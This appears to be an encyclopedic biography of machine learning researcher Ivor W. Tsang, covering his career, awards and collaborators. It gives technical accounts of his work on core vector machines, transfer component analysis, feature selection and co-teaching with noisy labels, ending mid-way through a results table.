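# Ivor W. Tsang: career and research from HKUST to A*STAR's Centre for Frontier AI Research

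## Posts, fellowships, honours and collaborators

Ivor W. Tsang is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. Since January 2022 he has directed the Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR), part of Singapore's public research agency, the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR). He is also an adjunct professor of computing at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), where he worked earlier. His official A*STAR biography, *Prof Ivor Tsang*, lists both posts.

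As a doctoral student in Hong Kong, Tsang worked on making a family of learning algorithms run on much larger data sets. In Singapore and then in Sydney, he turned to data that do not match the task or that have wrong labels. Much of his work at CFAR concerns the reliability of large AI models and AI agents. He nearly always publishes with others. By about September 2026, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Ivor W. Tsang*, listed 201 journal articles and 199 conference papers.

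### Hong Kong, Singapore, Sydney, Singapore

Tsang earned both his research degrees at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), an MPhil in 2003 and a PhD in 2007. James Kwok, a machine learning researcher, supervised both; his staff page, HKUST's *James Tin-Yau Kwok*, gives the years. HKUST scheduled the doctoral defence for 3 August 2007. The defence notice, HKUST's *Scaling up Support Vector Machines* (2007), is titled after the thesis and lists him as Wai-Hung Tsang; many of his early papers use Ivor Wai-Hung Tsang. The committee included Kwok, the physicist Michael Wong, and Chih-Jen Lin, an examiner from National Taiwan University.

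Tsang was at NTU from 2008 to 2014, according to dblp. He then moved to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), where he became Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Research Director of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute. A*STAR describes the institute as the largest of its kind in Australia.

According to his biography, Tsang won a Future Fellowship from the Australian Research Council (ARC), a national funder of research, in 2013, while he was still at NTU in Singapore. The grant record, Research Data Australia's *ARC Future Fellowships*, lists 31 March 2014 as the start of the funding period, and he left NTU that year. Since dblp gives only years, the month of the move is unclear, and his NTU and Australian posts may have overlapped for part of 2014.

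The fellowship was worth A$624,616 and funded a project called "Big Data Machines". Tsang proposed learning methods for data that grow simultaneously in volume, variety, number of measurements per item and number of categories. He promised theory, a software framework and an open-source website, and named social media, bioinformatics and business intelligence as applications. Future Fellowships support mid-career researchers for four years, according to UTS's *ARC Projects*, but Tsang's ran fourteen months longer, to 31 May 2019. Research Data Australia gives no reason for the difference.

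At UTS, Tsang received two more ARC grants under the Discovery Projects scheme, which funds research by individuals or teams. He held the first (2018 to 2021) with Yi Yang and Alexander Hauptmann, for research on how to make deep (many-layered) neural networks interpretable when examples are few. He held the second, "Adversarial Learning of Hybrid Representation", with Yulei Sui, Yang Liu and Klaus-Robert Müller. UTS dates it from 2020 to the end of 2023, nearly two years after he moved back to Singapore.

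### Fellowships and editorial posts

Tsang received his first notable award, a Microsoft Fellowship, in 2005 during his doctorate. In 2006 he won a best paper award at a postgraduate forum of the Hong Kong signal processing chapter of the IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers). HKUST lists both among the achievements of Kwok's students.

The IEEE later made him a Fellow, its highest grade of membership. In any year, it may raise no more than one in a thousand of its voting members to that grade. A*STAR's notice *IEEE Fellow* (13 January 2022) gives the grounds as "his contributions to large-scale machine learning and transfer learning". Transfer learning means using what was learned on one task or data source to do better on another. Tsang took over CFAR in the same month as the notice, but he did the work it honours in Hong Kong, at NTU and in Sydney.

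Tsang's main editorial post is associate editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* (TPAMI), where he has been in charge of the machine learning track since April 2026. The journal also covers computer vision and pattern recognition. A*STAR's *Professor Ivor Tsang Appointed Associate Editor-in-Chief of TPAMI* gives its 2025 impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite its recent articles, as 20.4. dblp lists three of Tsang's papers in the journal in 2025 and three more in 2026. He also serves as an area chair or senior area chair at the large machine learning conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, overseeing the review of submitted papers.

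In 2020 the AI 2000 list placed Tsang among its "Most Influential Scholars" for 2009 to 2019, in a category based on two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. According to his biography, he ranked first in Australia in that category. Kwok received an honourable mention for the same field and period.

### The paper prizes

Tsang's biography credits him with six paper awards. The awards vary in kind, and independent records support some better than others.

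The earliest honour dates from his student years. *The Pre-Image Problem in Kernel Methods* (Kwok and Tsang, 2004) gave a direct way to trace a point in a kernel method's transformed space back to an ordinary data point. It won the outstanding paper award of *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*, the journal that published it. The award is better dated to 2006 than to 2007, the year A*STAR gives. HKUST's departmental announcement, *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks Outstanding 2004 Paper Award (bestowed in 2006)* (2006), was online by 9 October 2006, and the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society, which gives the award, honours papers from two years before. Kwok lists it under 2004, the year of publication.

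A paper on recognising events in videos with the help of web data won the Best Student Paper Award at CVPR 2010, a leading computer vision conference. Lixin Duan was the first author, followed by Dong Xu, Tsang and Jiebo Luo. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Awards*, a committee appointed through the conference's programme chairs picks the winner, and only papers whose first author was a student at submission qualify. Tsang thus shares the honour as a senior co-author. TPAMI provides good supporting evidence for the award. Darrell, Hogg and Jacobs (2012), in *Special Editors´ Introduction to the Special Issue on Award-Winning Papers*, introduced nine prize-winning papers from the 2010 conference on pages 1665 and 1666, and the journal version of the video paper starts on page 1667.

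The only source for Tsang's 2014 Prize Paper Award from *IEEE Transactions on Multimedia* is A*STAR's biography, which does not name the paper. dblp lists two articles by Tsang in that journal between 2010 and 2014. One is a 2012 paper on finding images through their tags, written with Lin Chen, Dong Xu and Jiebo Luo, and the other is a 2014 paper on classifying and annotating images. The 2012 paper is more likely to have won, if only because a prize committee would have had time to consider it.

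The International Consortium of Chinese Mathematicians (ICCM) lists "Towards Ultrahigh Dimensional Feature Selection for Big Data", which Tsang wrote with Mingkui Tan and Li Wang in 2014, among the sixteen papers that received its 2019 Best Paper Award. Most of the other fifteen are in pure mathematics or statistics. The award covers the mathematical sciences broadly and is open to papers with at least one co-author of Chinese descent, according to Penn State's *Xue receives ICCM Best Paper Award* (2020).

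In 2024 Tsang shared the best paper award of the Conference on Parsimony and Learning (CPAL) with Yuangang Pan and Yinghua Yao, two of his former doctoral students. They had designed a method for clustering (grouping unlabelled data) that people can interpret more easily. A*STAR, the winners' employer, gives this account in *Best Paper Award at CPAL 2024*.

The title of the sixth, the "NeurIPS 2018 Most Influential Paper Award", is misleading because the award comes from Paper Digest, a New York company, rather than from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Paper Digest ranks past conference papers by their citations in research papers and granted patents. Its *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) puts Tsang's paper, *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018), at No. 7 for NeurIPS 2018 in the March 2026 edition. *Co-teaching* is about training neural networks when many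 of the labels are wrong. The company gives the same label to the other papers on its list, as Paper Digest's *Most Influential NEURIPS 2018 Paper* (2026) shows for the paper at No. 1, on neural ordinary differential equations. The conference's own best paper award went to four other papers, as Synced's *NeurIPS 2018 Opens; Best Papers Announced* (2018) reported. Seventh place in the citation ranking is still strong evidence that other researchers used Tsang's paper.

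### Collaborators

Kwok is the co-author who has worked with Tsang throughout his career. dblp lists four items they wrote together in 2026, twenty-two years after their prize-winning paper. During his Hong Kong years, Tsang also worked with Kai Zhang, another of Kwok's doctoral students, and with Sinno Jialin Pan and Qiang Yang. Pan, Tsang, Kwok and Yang published a widely used transfer learning method, first at a conference in 2009 and then in a journal in 2011.

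At NTU, Tsang wrote a series of papers with Dong Xu and Lixin Duan from 2009 onwards, mostly on images and video and on adapting a classifier from one source of data to another. He also worked with Yew-Soon Ong on transfer learning, often alongside Chun-Wei Seah, and on evolutionary search, which looks for good solutions by varying and selecting candidates. Mingkui Tan and Li Wang, his co-authors on the ICCM paper, were also collaborators in this period.

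In Sydney, the research on wrong labels brought in new collaborators. Bo Han first appears in 2016, on a paper with Tsang and Ling Chen, and Masashi Sugiyama joins them in 2018. *Co-teaching* has eight authors, including Quanming Yao, who was a doctoral student of Kwok's in Hong Kong, so the paper links the Sydney group to the old HKUST one. Another co-author, Xingrui Yu, co-wrote more than a dozen of Tsang's 2026 entries in dblp.

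Several of these ties involve CFAR. Joey Tianyi Zhou, who took his doctorate at NTU, published with Tsang and Sinno Pan in 2012 and continued to do so after Tsang left for Australia. He later worked for Sony in California. His conference organiser's profile from IJCNN, *Dr. Joey Zhou*, lists him as principal scientist and deputy director of CFAR, and also at Singapore Management University. He and Tsang still write together and published a paper on clustering in 2026.

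Three other CFAR scientists earned their doctorates at UTS. Yuangang Pan finished in 2020 under Tsang and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher before moving to Singapore. Yinghua Yao finished in 2023 under Tsang and Xin Yao, and Jing Li finished the same year. As of June 2026 all three were at the centre, according to A*STAR's *F(AI)rness without the full picture* (2026), and they had recently published a paper on algorithmic fairness with Tsang. Tsang has also continued to publish with older collaborators. Ong appears on several of his 2026 papers, and Duan and Sugiyama each appear on one from 2025.

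### Some basic terms

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples, called its training data, to assign new examples to categories. For instance, it can learn to sort new emails from thousands that people have marked as spam or not spam. The program receives each example as a list of numbers, called features. For an email, these might be the number of times each word occurs.

The simplest classifiers are linear. They multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and a constant, and choose the category by whether the total is above or below zero. The total is w·x + b, where x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b the constant. With two features, each example is a point on a plane, and the classifier divides the plane with a straight line.

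A straight line can't separate two categories if one forms a ring around the other. A kernel method compares examples through a similarity function, the kernel, which amounts to working in a space with many more dimensions. For two examples x and z with two features each, one possible kernel is k(x, z) = (x·z)². This equals the ordinary dot product of the two points after each point (x₁, x₂) is replaced by (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). In those three dimensions a flat plane can separate the ring from its centre, because the squared distance from the middle, x₁² + x₂², is the sum of two of the new features. The program never has to write out the new coordinates, which would be impossible for some widely used kernels because their spaces have infinitely many dimensions.

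A support vector machine (SVM) is a kernel classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, meaning the largest gap between the boundary and the nearest training examples on either side. If the weights w are scaled so that the nearest examples score exactly +1 and −1, the full width of the gap is 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Training therefore finds the shortest w that keeps every example on its own side of the gap, usually allowing exceptions at a penalty. Only the examples at the edge of the gap, or on the wrong side of that edge, determine the result. These are the support vectors, and the trained SVM classifies a new example using only its kernel similarity to them.

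## Doctoral work at HKUST: making kernel methods fast

A trained SVM uses only its support vectors, but training has to find them among all the examples. Standard training solves an optimisation problem with one variable per example. With m examples, this takes time proportional to m³, and storing the kernel similarity of every pair takes memory proportional to m².

Training on ten times as many examples therefore takes 1,000 times as long and needs 100 times the memory. If 10,000 examples take a minute, 100,000 take almost 17 hours and a million take nearly two years. At eight bytes per similarity, 10,000 examples need 0.8 gigabytes of memory, 100,000 need 80 and a million need 8,000. Tsang and Kwok ran most of their mid-2000s experiments on a PC with half a gigabyte of memory.

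Programs of the time avoided working with the full table of similarities at once. LIBSVM, a widely used package, adjusts just two variables at a time. Tsang, Kwok and Cheung (2005) reported in *Core Vector Machines* that the training time of the best programs grew in practice somewhere between m and m^2.3, but no theorem guaranteed this. They also noticed that these programs only approximate the best solution, stopping once the remaining error falls below a set tolerance. They looked for a method that takes advantage of this tolerance and has provable limits on time and memory.

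### The core vector machine

They found one in geometry. The minimum enclosing ball of a set of points is the smallest ball that contains all of them. In 2002 Bădoiu and Clarkson had shown how to approximate it from a small subset of the points, called a core set. Tsang, Kwok and Cheung showed that training certain SVMs amounts to finding such a ball in the kernel's space.

The equivalence needs a condition on the kernel: k(x, x) must equal the same constant κ for every example x. The popular Gaussian kernel, k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/β), meets it because every point is at distance zero from itself, so κ = 1. Any other kernel meets it after normalisation. To find the ball, a program looks for weights αᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, that maximise

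Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Under the condition, the first sum always equals κ, so the program can ignore it. What remains has the same form as the training problem of an SVM that penalises the squares of its errors. For two classes with labels y = +1 and −1, the kernel becomes

k̃ = yᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) + yᵢyⱼ + δᵢⱼ/C,

where C sets the penalty for errors and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The labels flip one class to the opposite side of the origin. Instead of separating two classes, the program now looks for one direction in which all the points lie well away from the origin, and the centre of the ball gives that direction. The weights and the constant of the classifier can be read off the centre.

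The core vector machine (CVM) then works as follows:

1. Start the core set with two examples that are far apart.
2. Find the smallest ball around the core set.
3. Enlarge its radius by a factor of 1 + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. If no example lies outside, stop.
4. Otherwise add the example furthest from the centre to the core set and go back to step 2.

Suppose the examples are the points 0, 1, ..., 10 on a line, and the core set starts as {0, 4}. The first ball has centre 2 and radius 2. For any small ε, several points lie outside the enlarged ball, and the furthest is 10, which is 8 from the centre. The core set becomes {0, 4, 10}, and the new ball has centre 5 and radius 5. It contains all eleven points, so the method stops with only three of them in the core set. The point 4 stays in the core set because the CVM never removes a point, even though 0 and 10 alone determine the final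 ball.

In an SVM, the point furthest from the centre is the example that the current classifier handles worst. Finding it exactly requires checking all m examples in every round. Tsang and colleagues instead checked a random sample of 59. The furthest point in such a sample has a 95% chance of being among the furthest 5% overall.

With the exact search, the method needs at most 2/ε rounds and adds one example in each, so the size of the core set is of order 1/ε, regardless of the number of examples, m. The time is of order m/ε² + 1/ε⁴, which is linear in m for a fixed ε, and the memory is of order 1/ε², not counting storage of the data. With random sampling, the bounds are of order 1/ε⁸ for time and 1/ε⁴ for memory, and neither depends on m.

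These bounds are a poor guide to actual running times. The experiments used ε = 10⁻⁶, for which 2/ε is two million, more than the number of examples in most of the data sets. The CVM was fast because the core sets were in practice far smaller than the bound, and the theory does not explain why.

### The 2005 experiments

Tsang and colleagues compared the CVM with LIBSVM and with three programs in the slower language MATLAB: LSVM, RSVM and SimpleSVM. All used the Gaussian kernel.

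In the checkerboard test, a classifier must learn the two colours of a 4 × 4 board from random points on it. The CVM trained on a million points in under 13 seconds. On the same machine, RSVM needed too much memory to train on more than 10,000 points, and SimpleSVM on more than 30,000. LIBSVM was faster than the CVM below 10,000 points.

On forest cover records, with up to 522,911 training examples, the CVM's time and memory use stopped growing at around 100,000 examples. When the team trained LIBSVM on a random sample of 100,000, it was less accurate than the CVM. On 266,079 images of the digits 0 and 1, the CVM's time and memory use levelled off at about 30,000 examples. On a face detection task with up to 889,986 images, both kept rising, though the CVM was still much faster than LIBSVM. LIBSVM was faster on a small benchmark of about 32,000 examples. The CVM was generally about as accurate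 as its rivals.

The best-known result comes from the intrusion data of a 1999 data mining competition, where the task was to tell normal network connections from attacks. The data has 4,898,431 training records and 311,029 test records, and the test records include 14 types of attack that do not appear in training. The team compared its results with those Yu, Yang and Han published in 2003.

| Method | Examples given to the SVM | Test errors | SVM training time (s) | Other processing (s) |
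|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, 0.01% | 515 | 25,030 (8.0%) | 0.12 | 503 |
| Random sample, 5% | 245,364 | 25,587 (8.2%) | 15,827 | 524 |
| Active learning (picks informative examples) | 747 | 21,634 (7.0%) | 94,192 in total | – |
| CB-SVM (clusters the data first) | 4,090 | 20,938 (6.7%) | 7.6 | 4,745 |
| CVM | 4,898,431 | 19,513 (6.3%) | 1.4 in total | – |

The times are not directly comparable because Yu and colleagues used an 800 MHz Pentium 3 and the CVM team used a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4. The CVM team gave the times for reference only. The problem was also easy in one respect, since the CVM needed a core set of just 55 examples, 20 of which became support vectors. The lower error rate is more impressive than the speed, although some of the gain over CB-SVM may come from the Gaussian kernel, as CB-SVM is limited to straight boundaries.

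### A more general version

The condition on the kernel ruled out some common tasks. Support vector regression, which predicts a number instead of a category, does not fit the CVM's form, and neither does an SVM that penalises errors on a rare class more heavily. In *Generalized Core Vector Machines*, Tsang, Kwok and Zurada (2006) removed the restriction by giving every point one extra coordinate and requiring the centre of the ball to be zero there. The program can choose these coordinates so that all points are equally far from the origin, whatever the kernel. In regression, the extra coordinate also encodes the number to be predicted. The bounds on time and memory stay the same.

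They tested the regression version against two established programs, LIBSVM and SVMlight, on five data sets, the largest with 200,000 artificial examples. Their version was faster on four of the five, and its errors were similar except on small training sets, where they were larger. It also kept far fewer support vectors, which makes predictions faster.

### Criticism and revision

Loosli and Canu (2007) challenged the 2005 results in *Comments on the "Core Vector Machines"*, which appeared in the same journal. They worked at INSA Rouen in France, and Loosli had written the SimpleSVM toolbox, one of the programs the CVM had beaten. They knew SimpleSVM could do better on the checkerboard test than the 2005 paper reported, so they reran the test.

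With the original settings, including C = 1,000, they got similar results. They then raised C to 100,000, a natural choice because a boundary can separate the checkerboard's two colours perfectly. SimpleSVM and LIBSVM now made no test errors, but the CVM's error rate became unstable and its training time grew very fast with the number of examples. At low values of C, the CVM was the most accurate of the three, and SimpleSVM ran out of memory.

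Loosli and Canu attribute much of this to the stopping rule. In a standard SVM, every example should score at least 1 on its own side of the boundary, and training stops when none falls short by more than ε. The CVM's weights αᵢ add up to 1, which scales the target score down from 1 to a smaller number, ρ. As C or the number of examples grows, ρ shrinks, but the permitted shortfall stays at about ε(κ + 1 + 1/C).

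With a Gaussian kernel, a large C and ε = 10⁻⁶, the permitted shortfall is about 0.000002. If ρ is 0.001, the shortfall is 0.2% of the target and does no harm. If ρ is 0.000001, the shortfall is twice the target, and the CVM can stop while examples are still on the wrong side. The 2005 guarantee still holds, but it is of little use here because it covers the squared radius of the ball, κ + 1 + 1/C − ρ, which a tiny ρ hardly affects.

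Random sampling may add to the problem. If 1% of the examples lie outside the enlarged ball, a sample of 59 misses all of them more than half the time. The CVM repeats the check a few times before stopping, which reduces the risk. Loosli and Canu did not settle the effect of sampling, and they could not explain why the core set grew so large at high C.

Their evidence comes from a single artificial problem, and most of their comparisons use at most 30,000 points, well below the sizes for which Tsang's group designed the CVM. It still refutes the general claim that the CVM is as accurate as other SVM programs. It is also relevant to the intrusion result, for which Tsang and colleagues set C to a million.

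Tsang and his co-authors do not seem to have published a direct reply. Later in 2007, Tsang, Kocsor and Kwok introduced a revised method, the ball vector machine (BVM), in *Simpler Core Vector Machines with Enclosing Balls*. It fixes the radius in advance, so the program no longer has to solve an optimisation problem in every round. When it finds a point outside the enlarged ball, it moves the centre towards that point until the original ball just touches it. On the line from 0 to 10, with the radius fixed at 5 and the centre starting at 0, picking the point 10 moves the centre to 5, and the ball then covers the whole line. For the SVM, Tsang and his colleagues set the radius to the square root of k̃(x, x). This radius is never too small, and they argued that it is close to the true minimum for large data sets with many features.

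The paper does not cite Loosli and Canu, but it varies both ε and C. Across values of C from 0.1 to 10,000 on three data sets, the BVM was nearly always about as accurate as LIBSVM. The test doesn't settle Loosli and Canu's objection, because it left out the original CVM and never raised C to 100,000, where they had found problems.

The CVM also did worse in the new timings. With ε = 10⁻⁶, as in 2005, it was slower than a newer version of LIBSVM on all nine data sets that both could handle. On the 266,079 digit images, the CVM took 1,753 seconds, LIBSVM 1,578 and the BVM 324. Tsang and colleagues now suggested ε = 10⁻⁴ for the BVM, which cut its time on the digits to 150 seconds and made it faster than LIBSVM on five of the nine sets.

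Only the CVM and the BVM could process the intrusion data, and both took less than a second. The CVM's accuracy was 92.4% with a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁶ but fell to 81.7% at 10⁻⁴. The BVM was much less sensitive to the tolerance, with an accuracy of 92.0% at every setting.

### The pre-image problem

Tsang's prize-winning paper with Kwok addressed a different problem, how to get from a point in the kernel's space back to an actual input. One way to clean up a noisy image is to map it into that space and keep only the main directions in which clean images vary. Usually no image corresponds exactly to the resulting point, so the program has to find one that comes close. An earlier method improved a guess step by step, but it was unstable and depended on the starting guess. Kwok and Tsang measured the distances from the point to its ten nearest training images, converted them into distances between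 ordinary images, and solved directly for the image that fitted them best. They compared this to locating an object by satellite. In a 2003 conference version, they had reported that on handwritten digits with 300 training images per digit, their method raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.32 to 6.36 decibels, against 5.90 for the earlier method. With 60 training images the gap was small, 4.64 to 4.50. They used the clean test images to decide how many directions to keep, which nobody could do in practice. Abrahamsen and Hansen later found, in *Input Space Regularization Stabilizes Pre-images for Kernel PCA De-noising*, that three widely used methods gave unstable results on the same collection of digits.

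### Large-scale learning today

This work is now of historical interest, since large-scale learning mostly means training neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs). Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, so the computation per step does not depend on the size of the data set. Kernel SVMs are still used for smaller problems. In *Recipe for Fast Large-scale SVM Training*, Glasmachers (2022) called SVMs a standard tool, particularly for data in tables, but long training times were still the main drawback of the kernel versions. Researchers had mostly tried to shorten them with either approximate solvers, such as the CVM, or GPUs, and Glasmachers combined the two.

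## Work at NTU and UTS: learning from mismatched and mislabelled data

The core vector machine works well only if new examples resemble the training data and the training labels are right. At NTU and UTS, Tsang and his co-authors worked on what to do when one of these conditions fails.

### Transfer component analysis

Suppose a program has to work out from WiFi signals which of two rooms a phone is in. One access point is near room A and the other is near room B. In room A the phone measures signal strengths of −50 and −70 (higher is stronger), and in room B it measures −70 and −50. If the program looks only at the first signal and chooses room A when it is above −60, it makes no mistakes. A few weeks later, both signals are weaker by 15. The phone now measures −65 and −85 in room A and −85 and −65 in room B, so the program chooses room B in both cases.

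This is a problem of domain adaptation, the kind of transfer learning in which the task stays the same but the data come from a different distribution. The old, labelled data are the source domain and the new, unlabelled data the target domain. Labelling the new data would solve the problem, but someone would have to walk around the building with a phone and record its position each time.

In the example, the difference between the two signals also solves the problem, because that difference is +20 in room A and −20 in room B in both periods. Transfer component analysis (TCA) searches for such features automatically. Pan, Tsang and colleagues introduced it in a 2009 IJCAI conference paper and gave the full account in a 2011 journal paper, both titled *Domain Adaptation via Transfer Component Analysis*.

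TCA needs a measure of how far apart two sets of data are. Comparing their averages is not enough, since the sets {−1, 1} and {−3, 3} both average zero. If each number comes with its square, the averages do differ, because the squares average 1 in one set and 9 in the other. A kernel adds features of this sort without writing them out. The measure, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the squared distance between the two averages in the kernel's space:

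‖(1/n₁) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/n₂) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ)‖²

Here the x's are the n₁ source examples, the z's are the n₂ target examples, and φ gives an example's position in the kernel's space. The program can compute this from kernel similarities alone, by adding the average similarity within the source to the average within the target and subtracting twice the average between them. With suitable kernels and enough data, the result approaches zero only if the two distributions are the same.

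A small distance is not sufficient either. An access point out of range of both rooms gives the same reading everywhere, so its signal matches perfectly across the two periods and is useless. TCA therefore also preserves the variance of the data. It looks for a matrix W that minimises

tr(WᵀKLKW) + μ tr(WᵀW), subject to WᵀKHKW = I.

K is the table of kernel similarities between all n = n₁ + n₂ examples. Each of W's m columns defines one new feature, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The entries of L are 1/n₁² for two source examples, 1/n₂² for two target examples and −1/(n₁n₂) for one of each, so the first term is the distance between the domains in the new features. The second term keeps the weights in W small, and μ sets its strength. H subtracts the average, so the constraint gives every new feature the same fixed variance and makes the features uncorrelated. Without the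 constraint, setting all of W to zero would make the distance zero.

A single eigendecomposition gives W. Its columns are the m leading eigenvectors of (KLK + μI)⁻¹KHK, roughly the directions with the most variance relative to the distance between domains. To map a new example into the new features, the program computes its similarities to the n known examples and multiplies that vector by Wᵀ. Any ordinary classifier can then be trained on these features with the source labels.

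Pan, Kwok and Qiang Yang had pursued the same idea in 2008 with a method that couldn't handle new examples and whose running time grew with n^6.5, where n is the number of examples. TCA's running time grows with n², so doubling the data makes it four times slower, compared with about 90 times for the older method.

TCA assumes that once the two domains look alike, the same features also predict the same labels. Nobody can check this assumption without target labels. Tests by Pan and colleagues on artificial data show how much TCA's performance depends on it. TCA raised the accuracy of a simple classifier from 50% to 82% on one data set but lowered it from 69% to 56% on a second. A variant that also uses the source labels reached 79% on the second set. On another, where different directions separated the classes in the two domains, the variant reached 68%, compared with 90% for plain TCA.

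### Rooms and newsgroups

The indoor-location test used data from a 2007 competition, with 621 labelled WiFi measurements from one period and 3,128 from another. The team tested on 2,328 measurements from the second period and trained on the labelled data plus up to 800 unlabelled target measurements. TCA's average error was roughly two to three metres across a wide range of μ values. It beat methods that only preserve variance or only match the domains. The 2008 method was more accurate than TCA but much slower.

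The text test used posts from online newsgroups. A classifier had to separate posts on two broad topics, but the training and test posts came from different subtopics. Under recreation, for example, the training posts might be about cars and the test posts about hockey. Each task had 1,200 labelled source posts, 1,200 unlabelled target posts and 1,800 test posts. The table gives the accuracy of a linear SVM using all the words, ten features from principal component analysis (PCA), or ten features from TCA. PCA preserves variance but ignores the gap between domains.

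| Task | All words | PCA | TCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing or science | 68.3% | 68.7% | 70.4% |
| Recreation or talk | 72.3% | 88.3% | 87.7% |
| Recreation or science | 75.9% | 68.6% | 82.8% |
| Science or talk | 76.7% | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| Computing or recreation | 81.6% | 87.3% | 89.8% |
| Computing or talk | 90.5% | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Average | 77.5% | 80.9% | 84.0% |

About half of TCA's average gain over the plain SVM thus comes from reducing the number of features, which PCA also does. With 30 features instead of ten, TCA scored 82.4% and PCA 82.2%. Methods that keep the original features and give more weight to source examples resembling the target did slightly worse on average than the plain SVM.

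In March 2026, Paper Digest's citation ranking placed the 2009 version of TCA first among IJCAI 2009 papers. Researchers have since built the same distance measure into the training of neural networks, which learn their own features. The underlying problem remains in larger models. Chen, Yin and Tsang (2026) note in *Verification and Co-Alignment via Heterogeneous Consistency for Preference-Aligned LLM Annotations* that pretrained models often do worse when what a user wants differs from their training data.

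### Home videos

Tsang's prize-winning paper *Visual Event Recognition in Videos by Learning from Web Data* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2010) dealt with a similar mismatch. Few people had labelled home videos by event, while the web offered many roughly labelled videos that looked different from home videos. The paper's method used the web videos to make up for the shortage and needed only a small number of labelled home videos.

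Their program cut each video into blocks of space and time at several levels of detail. To compare two videos, it matched the blocks of one with the most similar blocks of the other, so the videos could match even if the same action occurred at different moments or in different parts of the picture. Duan and colleagues then trained SVMs on the web and home videos together, one set for each level and type of visual feature, and combined the SVMs, allowing for the differences between the two sources.

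Three years later, *Event Recognition in Videos by Learning from Heterogeneous Web Sources* (Chen, Duan and Xu, 2013) used YouTube and image search instead of labelled home videos. By 2025, general-purpose models trained largely on web data could name many everyday events in a video without task-specific training.

### Too many features

TCA replaces the original features with new ones, but sometimes it is more useful to keep only a small subset of the originals. Biologists, for example, may want to select fewer than 100 genes to study out of hundreds of thousands.

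A common way to do this is to penalise the sum of the absolute values of a linear classifier's weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Tan, Tsang and Wang (2014) pointed out in *Towards Ultrahigh Dimensional Feature Selection for Big Data* that the penalty also shrinks the weights of useful features. The program must also store a weight for every feature, which takes at least a terabyte of memory for a trillion features.

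They instead gave each feature j a scale dⱼ between 0 and 1 and capped the sum of the scales at a number B, which the user chooses. Their program never trains on all the features at once. In each round it scores every feature by

cⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in example i, yᵢ is the label (+1 or −1), and αᵢ is proportional to how far example i falls short of the margin. The B features with the largest cⱼ² are those that would help most with the examples the classifier still handles badly. The program adds them to its selection, retrains on the selected features only and repeats. The core vector machine builds up its set of examples in much the same way.

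The largest problems had tens of millions of examples and about 100 trillion features. Feature counts get this high when a program adds the product of every pair of features, since ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs. With the same number of features, Tan and colleagues' method was much more accurate than the absolute-weight penalty on five of six real data sets. A new solver made the method up to 1,000 times faster than their 2010 version. The choice of B still matters, because too large a value lets in useless features.

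Many feature selection methods of the time had to load the whole training set into memory. *Large-scale Online Feature Selection for Ultra-high Dimensional Sparse Data* (2014) proposes avoiding this with online learning, which updates the classifier as examples arrive. In 2025 and 2026, neural networks usually learned their own features from text and images, and feature selection remained useful mainly where people wanted a short list of measurements they could interpret.

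### Co-teaching

In Sydney, Tsang turned to label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data. Large neural networks can memorise wrong labels, but they tend to learn the correct ones first because those follow patterns shared by many examples. A high loss on an example means that the network's prediction fits the label badly, which early in training suggests that the label may be wrong.

In co-teaching, Han and colleagues train two networks that start from different random weights, and each selects low-loss examples for the other to learn from. If a single network chose its own examples, learning from a mislabelled one would make it more likely to select that example again. Tsang was the seventh author, and his Future Fellowship helped fund the work.

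Suppose a batch of ten photos has 40% noise, with right labels on photos 1 to 6 and wrong ones on 7 to 10. Each network computes its loss on all ten and selects the six with the lowest loss, and the other network trains only on those six. If network A selects photos 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, and network B selects 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, each trains on five right labels and one wrong one, so the share of wrong labels falls from 40% to 17%. A has started to fit the wrong label on photo 7 but does not train on it in this round. B does train on it but has not already fitted that label, and Han and colleagues argue that a network in this state is largely robust to the error.

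The networks begin by using all the examples and gradually drop more. After T passes through the data, the share they keep is

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1),

where τ is the noise rate. With τ = 0.4, they keep eight of the ten photos after five passes and six from the tenth pass on.

The team tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small colour photos in ten or 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They deliberately corrupted the training labels and left the test labels clean. Under symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any other category, while under pair noise each category is mislabelled only as one particular other, as when people confuse two similar breeds of dog. Pair noise is harder because the right label has a smaller lead over the wrong ones. With ten categories and 50% symmetric noise, the right label is 44 percentage points more common than any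 wrong one, but with 45% pair noise the gap is only ten points.

The table compares co-teaching with ordinary training and two of the five rival methods. F-correction estimates how often each category is mislabelled as another and adjusts for it. The version of MentorNet in these tests trains a single network on the examples for which that network has a low loss.

| Data and noise | Ordinary | F-correction | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
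|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pair 45% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| MNIST, symmetric 50% | 66.1% | 79.6% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, symmetric 20% | 94.1% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 49.5% | 6.6% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.9% | 59.8% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 76.3% | 84.6% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
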